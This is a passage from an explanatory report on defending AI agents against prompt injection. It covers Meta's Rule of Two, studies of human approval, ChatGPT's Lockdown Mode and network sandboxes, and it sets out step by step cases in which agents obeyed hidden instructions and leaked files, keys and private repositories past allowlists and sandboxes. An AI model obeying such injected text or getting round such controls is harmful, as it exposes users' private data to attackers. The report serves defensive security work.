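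Timing matters as well. Dongol modelled a set of small agents mathematically and checked the proofs with the program Isabelle/HOL. The models assume the worst about the language model: the attacker decides which untrusted text it obeys and when. A defence passes the strictest test only if the attacker can achieve no more than they could against an agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Several of Dongol's agents differ only in when they lose their tools:

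- An agent that lost its tools before it first read untrusted text passed.
- An agent that read an email, then a secret, and only then lost its tools failed, because the injection could send the secret first.
- An agent that lost its tools after the email but before the secret also failed. The injection could act before the tools were gone and send whatever the agent already had in memory.
- An agent that got its tools back for the next task while the old email was still in its context failed. It passed when each task began with a fresh session.

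In Meta's example, as with the third agent, the agent reads untrusted text, then loses external communication, then opens private data. Removing communication therefore protects only what the agent opens afterwards. Anything private in the user's prompt or the developer's instructions is exposed while the agent is online. Meta can accept a hijacked agent during that phase only if the agent has nothing worth stealing.

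After a complete switch, injected text can still influence which internal files the agent opens, what it leaves out and what it tells the user. If the agent researched a supplier online and then read the company's contract with that supplier, a poisoned web page could make it falsely report that the contract has no penalty clause. Meta treats misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not address. But the consequences may be greater if the user acts on the answer by paying an invoice or pasting text somewhere public.

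The switch also means that once the agent has read the contract, it can't email the supplier or go back to the web. To do either, the user has to open a new session, and if they paste in a summary from the old one, any injected text in it comes along. An agent that saves memories could carry the text over by itself, as ChatGPT's Mac app once did. A strict reading of C would prevent this, because saving a memory changes state.

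### The "safe" label and other objections

Meta's original diagram showed the properties as three overlapping circles, with the overlap of any two labelled "Safe" and the centre "Danger" (Conffab, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). Willison objected to the "Safe" label within days, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to anything private. An exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

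Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but has no access to systems that matter for its user's security. Ayzenberg gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox or one isolated from the production systems that real customers or staff depend on. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

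The reply answers the objection with respect to the user's own security. It also makes AC narrower than it first appears, because a system counts as sensitive if a bad write to it would do serious damage. But the research assistant fills in forms on arbitrary websites, so an attacker could still use it to send spam to strangers. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not sufficiently address.

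The Rule of Two also treats each property as either present or absent, although an agent can have it to different degrees. In Dongol's banking example, an agent has to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. If the agent loses its payment tool on reading the bill, the attack fails, but so does the real payment. If it may pay only the user's known billers, the real payment goes through and the attacker's account gets nothing, though the injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. Both designs restrict C, but the rule doesn't specify how much restriction is enough. A developer could call an agent AB because it has an allowlist, even if the list is long and includes places where outsiders can read what the agent writes.

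Meta calls the rule a "supplement" to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, and a design that satisfies it can still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### How many agents have all three properties

The fallback to human approval would matter little if few agents needed it. Two studies have measured how common the combination is, both using criteria closer to Willison's trifecta than to Meta's wider properties. Their results differ greatly because they examined different things.

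In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send text to an external destination. A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three people checked its work. The researchers then ran the suspicious tools to test whether they had these abilities, and confirmed 1,062 tools on 370 servers. Only two servers had all three abilities among their confirmed tools. The true numbers are probably higher, since about 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, and others failed to run reliably.

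To test servers in combination, Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains of three tools, nine of them from different servers and one from a single Microsoft 365 server. They connected each chain to the coding application Cursor, set Cursor to run without approvals and asked it to fetch a page or message containing an injection. In ten trials per chain, nine chains leaked private data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials overall. The chain that leaked nothing combined tools for web pages, work plans and a music collection, which the model had little reason to use together.

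In a further test on one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed. The success rates are therefore specific to the group of 2025 models tested. But servers that each lack the full set can supply it together, whichever model is used.

Nearly all finished agent products combine private data, untrusted input and external communication. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer-service agents. According to Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, 98% had all three properties. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) says the two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent. Help Net Security calls the assessment independent, but Adversa AI, a security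 company, publishes it on its own site.

The 98% figure is based on each product's documented default configuration, according to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, so it does not account for changes customers make, such as turning on an optional sandbox. An agent meets the third criterion if it has any default channel for sending data outside its operator's "trust boundary", so an agent that asks permission before sending would presumably still count. The researchers chose the 100 products for their market relevance, so they are not a random sample. Even so, the result suggests that under Meta's rule most agents on sale would need either a restriction that their default settings lack or someone to supervise them. Supervision may come too late for many of them, because Neelou and colleagues found that 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond.

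### Whether people refuse dangerous actions

Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, in which other models make the approval decisions in Claude Code, included a test of how well people make those decisions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

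Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. At least in this study, people and the classifier were not catching different kinds of danger.

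Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Shell commands are also harder to judge than the draft emails in Meta's example, where a user might notice an unfamiliar recipient. The exact figure may differ for other agents, but it would have to be several times higher before approval could count as a reliable safeguard.

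Usage data suggests that many people avoid the decision altogether. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands are probably harmless. But 62% of users have turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

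Clicking "don't ask again" is particularly risky, judging by Dongol's models. The defence failed when the user approved a tool, because the injection could use that approval to send its own message, but it held when the user approved one exact call with a fixed recipient and contents, provided that the AI model did not keep obeying the injection forever. However, the proof assumes that the user's approval is trustworthy, so it does not cover a user who approves the attacker's call, as most of Anthropic's testers did even though they all saw the exact command.

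Asking for approval less often might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay attention when a decision is infrequent and clearly matters to their work. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, and an injection that arrives after approval would not appear in the plan.

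Meta's wording also permits "another reliable means of validation", which could be a model. Meta says it will research oversight agents for this purpose, since some useful agents run in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Auto mode already uses a model this way. It did far better than the testers in Anthropic's study but, as Willison pointed out, would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. Nobody is available to approve the actions of an agent that runs overnight, so its developer must either accept a similar error rate or remove one of the three properties.

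## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: what a product loses when outbound requests are cut

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that removes most of the product's external communication instead of having a person or a second model judge each action. OpenAI offers it even on free accounts, so it is probably the best available test of whether a mass-market assistant can do without outbound requests.

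### From executives to free accounts

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said the mode was for a small group of very security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. At first only organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could turn it on. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* lists the personal plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro.

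In December 2026 the mode is still optional, and its availability varies by account and workspace. OpenAI's descriptions have become a little more cautious. In February, OpenAI described the mode as "deterministically preventing" outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, as quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). By June it wrote "limiting" instead. In June it also called prompt injection "not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. On its current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI calls prompt injection a known risk whenever an AI system processes untrusted content.

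### What each restriction closes

The most important restriction is on browsing. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A prompt injection can still make the model request a URL containing a password, but the attacker's server never receives the request.

This should also defeat Ayush Paul's attack with prepared links, because the attacker would have no log to read. The defense works only if the cache never fetches a missing page on demand.

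The table below lists all the restrictions. OpenAI explains the purpose of only some of them, so the other explanations in the middle column are based on how the features work.

| Restriction | Outlet it closes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing uses cached pages only | Page requests with stolen data in the address | Current information; some results are stale or missing |
| ChatGPT fetches no images from the web and may show none in ordinary answers | Image requests with stolen data in the address | Pictures in answers |
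| Deep research is off | The many searches and page visits of a long research run | Long research reports, including shopping research |
| Agent mode is off | Forms, messages and other actions on websites | Tasks such as bookings and purchases |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot use the network | Requests from a program instead of from ChatGPT itself | Programs that need live data |
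| ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis | Requests for a file at an address the attacker chose | Convenience; the user has to download the file and upload it |

OpenAI could in principle have kept deep research by running it on cached pages, but the company says it completely turns off features for which it can't give strong deterministic guarantees.

Ordinary conversation, file uploads, analysis of uploaded files and image generation still work. A lawyer who uploads a contract and asks for its termination clauses loses almost nothing. But the cached pages may be too old to show whether the other party filed for bankruptcy this morning. ChatGPT also can no longer fill in a court's online form.

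### What the mode leaves alone

Injections can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode through a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Meta's AB configuration has the same limit.

The mode also leaves memory unchanged, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. In principle, an injection in an uploaded file could get ChatGPT to save a private detail as a memory, and a later chat with the mode off could send it out. Turning the mode off partway through a chat is a more direct risk, because the file and any instructions hidden in it are still in the context window. One of Dongol's model agents failed for the same reason. Starting a new chat before turning the mode off would be safer, though anything saved in memory would remain.

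In Lockdown Mode, users can still share conversations, and OpenAI may still use conversations to improve its models if the user's data settings allow it. Users might expect from the name that the mode prevents both, though neither is an attack. The mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network controls.

### Connected apps

ChatGPT can also connect to outside services, such as document stores and calendars, through apps and MCP servers. An app can send data out even when browsing is cut off. OpenAI treats apps differently depending on who manages the account.

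On personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts, the mode blocks live access to external services. It also blocks apps' write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", and disables ChatGPT's finance features and shopping agents. The Decoder reported in June that apps could use data they had already synced, but that the mode blocked live access and write actions. The newer wording seems to allow some writes, but OpenAI's help page does not explain which ones conflict.

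In June, users also could not combine Lockdown Mode with Developer Mode, which lets them connect MCP servers of their choosing. Turning on either one switched off the other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns that in Developer Mode a malicious MCP server may try to steal information, and that the model can destroy data by making a mistake during a write.

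In managed workspaces, such as a company's Enterprise account, an administrator creates a role, marks it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. The role's restrictions override permissions from a person's other roles. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in these workspaces. Because some important work depends on apps, OpenAI lets administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, to allow. For example, they can let people search documents but not edit them.

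A free account can therefore have tighter restrictions on apps than an executive's account at a company with a permissive administrator. This is a little odd, since OpenAI first built the feature for executives, but companies have more use for connected apps and usually have someone whose job is to assess them.

### OpenAI's ranking of app actions

To help administrators choose, OpenAI sorts app actions by how easily they could leak data. It recommends against allowing the high-risk ones for people in Lockdown Mode:

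- **High risk:** any read or write in an untrusted app; writes in a trusted app when many people can see the result, or when the administrator isn't sure who can.
- **Medium risk:** searches of an index that the administrator manages; reads in a trusted app; writes in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result.

OpenAI has no low-risk category. Even reads can be risky, because a live search sends the search terms to the service, and an injection could put private data in those terms. The operator of an untrusted service might be the attacker. ChatGPT avoids some of these requests when it searches an index, which is a stored copy. Reads can also supply private data that an injection then sends out by another route.

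For writes in trusted apps, the ranking depends on whether an attacker could see what the write leaves behind. OpenAI says administrators should not allow a write unless they can confirm that its effect is hidden from an attacker. SecurityBrief UK reported an earlier version of the ranking with the same reasoning, in which OpenAI called writes inherently riskier because they create an observable side effect.

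The ranking covers only data leaks. A prompt injection that deleted every entry in a private calendar would not expose any data to an outsider, so the deletion could still count as medium risk. Under Meta's Rule of Two, it would count as a change of state.

### Classifying a wiki, a ticket queue and a calendar

Suppose a company puts its legal team in a Lockdown Mode role, and the lawyers want ChatGPT to use the company wiki, the customer-support ticket queue and their own calendars. The company trusts the makers of all three products, so reads are medium risk and the administrator allows them, but writes need more thought.

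All staff can read most of the wiki, contractors can read some of it, and one section is a public help site. Writes are therefore high risk, even though the lawyers say they would edit only their own section, which five colleagues can see. An injection could make the agent edit a different page, so the administrator has to consider the most widely visible page the agent can change. If the wiki can limit the connection to the lawyers' section, writes there become medium risk.

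Replies in the ticket queue are high risk, even though the queue belongs to the company, because anyone can become a customer, open a ticket and read the replies. Internal notes that only support staff can see might be medium risk, provided the app offers them as a separate action. If one "update ticket" action covers both replies and notes, the administrator should leave it off. Strangers write much of the text in the queue, so it is also a likely entry point for prompt injection, a risk the ranking doesn't measure.

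Creating a calendar event is medium risk, though the calendar looks the safest because only its owner can see an event without guests. Many calendar services email an invitation to every guest, so an injection could make the agent add the attacker as a guest and paste part of a contract into the event's description. The administrator should allow new events only if the connection cannot add outside guests. Even a message to the user's own inbox can leak data if opening it loads an image from the attacker's server.

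### When approval covers only one route

The administrator might instead allow the ticket replies but have a lawyer approve each one. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise*, gives a similar example, in which an agent reads sensitive customer cases and drafts a reply that it cannot send without approval. The approval limits what the agent can send by that route, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and could disclose them through "another permitted path".

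At the law team's company, the wiki could be the second path. A lawyer might reject a suspicious ticket reply containing a contract, while the agent posts the same contract on a public wiki page without needing approval. The administrator therefore has to find every action that could send data to an attacker and require approval for each one.

OpenAI also warns against treating approval of a familiar service as approval of everything it can do, because searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks. An update can add a write action to a read-only connector, so OpenAI recommends keeping new actions off until someone has reviewed them. It also wants companies to test capabilities in combination, because a system that can both access sensitive data and send information externally can disclose that data.

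When a person must approve an action, OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of the service. These details should help a lawyer notice an unfamiliar guest on a calendar event. They may not be enough, since most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a dangerous command that they could read in full.

### The preview that got around the mode

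The security company Check Point found a way to send data out of ChatGPT while Lockdown Mode was on, as The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November.

The flaw was in a feature that displays web code from a chat as a working page. The page ran in a sandbox that was supposed to block outside connections unless the user agreed to them. Check Point found that a page could open a window that was not covered by the sandbox or Lockdown Mode. An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share.

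*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Check Point demonstration in which a malicious GPT in the desktop app silently sent chat messages to the researchers' server, with no click from the user. In a browser, the user first had to click inside the preview. Check Point said the flaw could also have exposed whole chat histories and uploaded files, but its demonstration took only messages. Nobody has reported an attack on real customers, though Check Point did not establish how long the flaw had been exploitable.

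Brinsa also notes that the preview was not on OpenAI's published list of restricted features, although OpenAI introduced it in the same month as Lockdown Mode. The preview window opened on the user's own device, so the connection did not have to pass through OpenAI's network. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise that browsing sent no live requests from its network while the data still leaked.

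Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a similar, earlier gap, a hidden outbound path from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's documentation said this environment had no direct internet access, but the environment could still look up the names of other computers, the same weakness as in Claude Code's "ping" command. OpenAI finished fixing the gap on 20 February, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode.

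These flaws are easier to fix than a weakness in a model's judgement. OpenAI removed the permissions that let the preview open its window, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked. Rewording the injection would not bring it back. But because the mode works by switching off particular features, someone has to check every new feature for another way to send data out. OpenAI says the mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and new techniques as remaining risks.

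### Is it worth the cost?

Like Willison, The Next Web approved of the mode. It thought the tradeoff worthwhile for anyone handling sensitive data, but said the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Both points seem fair, because outbound requests are essential for someone who wants ChatGPT to act on websites but not for someone who mainly uses it to discuss uploaded documents.

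OpenAI says the mode is not for everyone. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote in a post that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*).

Willison inferred from Lockdown Mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's February announcement largely supports this. In it, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some network features and acknowledged that the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address the risks of those features. The default settings do include protections such as sandboxing, monitoring and checks on web addresses that might carry data out, so Willison's inference does not imply that theft from ordinary users is common.

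The inconvenience could also undermine the protection. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Personal users can avoid Lockdown Mode without switching tools, by turning it off for any chat in which it gets in the way.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use the mode or how often they switch it off. No independent study seems to have run the same attacks with the mode on and off. Check Point's work shows that one route existed, but not how much the mode reduces the overall risk. The clearest evidence about demand is that OpenAI leaves the mode off by default, which suggests it doesn't expect most users to accept the loss.

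## Coding agents with restricted networks: Codex and Claude Cowork

A coding agent might lose less than ChatGPT without outbound requests, because most of what it works on is already in the project folder. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex without internet access. It added access on 3 June 2025 but left it off by default, according to Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025). This history suggests that an offline coding agent was useful enough to sell, but that some users wanted internet access.

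### What the work needs from outside

Most software depends on packages, which are other people's code that a tool such as npm or pip downloads. The agent may also need current documentation, and someone has to upload the finished work to a version-control service such as GitHub. The model usually runs on its vendor's servers, so the agent needs a constant connection to them.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex handles packages by splitting each cloud task into two phases. Setup scripts first install the packages with full internet access, and then the agent starts work offline. Before the agent starts, Codex also deletes any passwords and keys that the setup needed, so an injection can reach the code but not those secrets. For documentation, Codex by default searches a stored index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, much as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode.

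This arrangement suits fixing a bug in a project whose packages are already installed, but it works less well if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. Geordie AI's *Six practical security and governance steps for adopting Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent that cannot install a PDF or charting library because its network access is off.

Some tools fail even when the user permits their destination. Anthropic's guide to the Claude Code sandbox explains that permitted traffic must pass through a proxy, which most database clients and plain SSH connections do not use. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, does not work in the sandbox.

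The guide lists these failures but doesn't estimate how many coding tasks they disrupt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, gives a rough indication. It reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts after Anthropic introduced a sandbox that blocks network access by default and limits where commands can write. Most commands that used to need approval could apparently run inside those limits. But the figure doesn't measure how many tasks could be completed, because one failed download can stop a task even if its dozens of other commands can run.

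The same post gives a strong reason to accept some failures. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect, because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented this.

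### Default settings

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It reads and edits files in folders the user connects, and runs code to process them. The table shows the default network access for code that each agent runs. The settings come from the vendors' documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, except for those for Cowork's Team plan, which come from Geordie AI.

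| Agent | Default network access | How the user or administrator can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | Allow chosen domains, a preset list or the whole internet |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off | Approve individual commands, or turn access on |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Not restricted by the sandbox, which is off; once it is on, the allowlist starts empty | Approve each new domain, or list domains in advance |
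| Cowork, new Enterprise customers | Off | Allow package managers, chosen domains or everything |
| Cowork, Team plan | Package managers only | Add domains or allow everything |

Even with Claude Code's sandbox on, a command that fails inside it can run again outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or auto mode's classifier, or it runs without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can disable both behaviors.

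These settings also cover only part of what an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its web-fetching tool and MCP servers follow separate rules. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that Cowork's network setting does not cover web search, web fetching, connectors or the Chrome extension. A company could therefore select "no network access" and still have an agent that reads web pages and posts messages through a connector.

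Codex has similar gaps. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, reports that in April the company found an injection that stole whole emails from Codex in its default permissions mode, without any action by the user. The guide does not describe how the emails were sent out, but the network switch governs the commands Codex runs, while plugins for services such as email have their own controls.

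### How Cowork uploaded a user's files to a stranger

When Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, its code ran on the user's computer in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer that could connect only to a short list of domains. Two days after the release, on 14 January according to Willison (2026), PromptArmor published a way around the list in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

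The attack followed these steps:

1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, including loan estimates.
2. The user uploaded a Word document found online. It looked like a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a particular kind of work, but it also contained instructions in tiny white text on a white background.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the property documents with the skill, so Claude read the hidden instructions.
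4. Claude ran a command that uploaded the largest file it could find to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores files for Anthropic's customers. The command used an API key from the hidden text, which belonged to the attacker.
5. The network proxy checked the destination, found Anthropic's domain on the allowlist and let the upload through. Cowork did not ask the user for approval.
6. The file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could question Claude about it. It contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

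An API key identifies the customer making a request, so the Files API correctly stored the file in the key owner's account. The proxy also enforced its rule, but the rule permitted a domain without specifying whose account the agent could use there.

PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a malicious integration guide got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route. PromptArmor did not publish success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack could work but not how often it would.

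According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat application, and Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the first report to October 2025 but names Claude Code as the affected product.

Anthropic could not remove its own domain from the list because, in Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and had to contact the model from there. Instead, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the machine, which reads requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

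Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default on most plans, and a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the allowlist. Anthropic's architecture overview says code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass this proxy, but does not say whether the proxy also rejects other customers' keys.

### Shared services on an allowlist

Anthropic concluded from the case that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits everything the agent can do there, including uploading files to other people's accounts. An attacker may therefore be able to read what the agent uploads to any permitted service where the attacker can have an account, even if the service's operator is trustworthy.

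Such services are hard to avoid, even with Codex's preset list. A user who turns on internet access in the cloud version can choose "Common dependencies", a list of 71 domains that developers often need, including GitHub, GitLab, several package registries and Microsoft's azure.com. Anyone can open a GitHub account or rent a server on Azure.

Rehberger showed that Codex could leak data through azure.com, and PromptArmor wrote in May 2026 that the attack still worked. PromptArmor also says that a popular preset helps attackers, because they can prepare for its domains without knowing anything about the victim. It recommends leaving internet access off or, if a task needs it, allowing a short list of domains for that task alone. This takes more effort than choosing the preset, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can require trial and error.

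The list of domains an agent can reach can also be longer than the one the user wrote. In April 2026 Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents in Anthropic's cloud, and permitted a single GitHub domain. *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the sandbox's access token listed six more, including Anthropic's API and sentry.io, an error-reporting service. Anthropic needs some of these connections to run the product. Pluto Security did not demonstrate a leak through any of them, but an attacker can open a Sentry account as easily as an Anthropic one. The settings Anthropic showed the customer did not mention the extra domains, so even a careful administrator could not have assessed them.

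### A request log on Google's default list

An attacker may not need the agent to upload anything if a permitted service records the requests it receives. PromptArmor showed this with Google's coding tool Antigravity in a report that Willison covered on 25 November 2025.

In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asks for help connecting an application to an Oracle product and gives the agent a link to an online guide. The guide contains hidden instructions to collect code and credentials. A default privacy setting stops Antigravity's file reader from opening the credentials file, so the agent prints the file with a terminal command. It then writes the stolen data into a web address and has a second agent open that address in a browser.

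Antigravity had an allowlist for its browser, but Google's default list included webhook.site. This site gives anyone a web address and logs every request to that address. Developers can use it to test automated messages between programs, but an attacker can also use it to receive stolen data without running a server.

The attack required Antigravity's browser tools, which the user had to set up. PromptArmor otherwise accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. It found three other leaks that did not need the browser tools, so removing webhook.site from the list would not have been a complete fix.

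Google warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this as evidence that Google already knew of the risk, and published the flaw without first reporting it privately. Webhook.site was still on the default list in March 2026, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, a third-party source that may not be reliable on this point.

### A download counter on Hugging Face

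An attacker could see even less through CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code. Claude Code's web-fetching tool pre-approved the entire domain of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so it could fetch a file from any account there without asking the user. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that Hugging Face counts some of these fetches as downloads. An attacker who published the files could therefore watch the counts to learn which ones the agent had fetched.

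An attacker who can see how often each repository is fetched could use those counts to learn a key one character at a time. Suppose the key has 20 characters, each one of 64 possible symbols. The attacker publishes 1,280 repositories, one for every symbol in every position. The agent fetches a file from the 20 repositories that match the key, and the attacker reads the key from the 20 counts that rise. With a binary code, the attacker would need only 120 repositories, one for each bit, and the agent would make up to 120 fetches.

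In the similar attack with prepared links on Claude's chat application, Ayush Paul had to run the website that received the requests, but here the permitted service, Hugging Face, recorded them. The agent only read public files, so blocking write actions would not have stopped the attack. Claude Code's current sandbox would not have stopped it either, because the sandbox covers only shell commands.

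Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists versions 0.2.54 to 2.1.162 as affected. The flaw was made public on 23 June 2026 and rated medium severity. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record, classifies it partly as a permissive list of allowed inputs, which places the fault in the rule rather than in the model that followed the attacker's instructions.

### Tying a permitted service to the user's account

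The right fix depends on what the permitted service does with a request. A vendor can easily remove webhook.site from the default list of permitted sites, since few coding tasks need it. For Hugging Face, the vendor could allow certain pages and require the user's approval for the rest. Neither approach works for a service that the agent needs and that stores files for all its users, such as Anthropic's API.

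Codex can restrict its cloud agents to requests that normally only retrieve information. This restriction would have stopped an upload like the one in Cowork, but not the leaks through webhook.site or Hugging Face, where retrieving a page was enough to leak the data.

Anthropic's second proxy is a more precise solution because it ties the service to the user's own account. Large organisations can get a similar effect with tenant restrictions, described in Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). The organisation's network adds an identifier to every request to Anthropic, and Anthropic rejects requests from any other organisation's account. The feature is mainly meant to stop employees from switching to personal accounts, but it also covers API keys, so it should block an upload with an attacker's key. It only works on traffic that passes through the organisation's network, so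 it doesn't cover code running in Anthropic's cloud. It also isn't available on Team plans.

Both methods require a proxy that can decrypt traffic, because the account details are inside the encrypted request. Claude Code's own sandbox proxy does not decrypt traffic by default and checks only the destination's name. Anthropic's guide warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can therefore let data be stolen.

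Claude Code has an experimental setting that does decrypt traffic, to prevent an injection from stealing the user's key. It gives commands a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key only in requests to approved destinations. This does not stop an injection that contains the attacker's own key, as the one in Cowork did.

Tying a service to the user's account also assumes that outsiders cannot see what the account contains. This is reasonable for files uploaded to Anthropic, but not for GitHub, where one account can hold both private code and public pages. A request that copies the private code to a public page would carry the user's credentials, so it would pass the check.

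## A GitHub connector that copied private data into a public pull request

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated that an agent could leak private data without leaving its user's GitHub account. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger's post got the agent to copy details from the user's private projects to a page anyone could read.

The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, which lets a model read and change projects on the user's behalf. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server had all three abilities of the lethal trifecta, so a user could be at risk without combining it with other servers.

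### Repositories, issues and pull requests

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which hold each project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people with permission can read a private one.

An issue is a post on a repository's page that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally file one on a public repository.

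A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's files. People who can't change the project directly, or who want a colleague to check their work first, open a pull request to propose adding their commits to it. The project's maintainers accept or reject the request. On a public repository, anyone can read the proposed changes as soon as the pull request opens, and rejecting it doesn't hide them.

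### The path the data took

Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal information. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman repository. It looked like a suggestion for giving the game's author more recognition, but it contained instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the repository's open issues.
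3. The agent fetched the issues through the connector, and the attacker's text entered its context window.
4. The agent followed the instructions and read the user's private repositories. GitHub allowed this because the connector was using the owner's account.
5. The agent wrote what it had found into a commit and opened a pull request on the Pacman repository.
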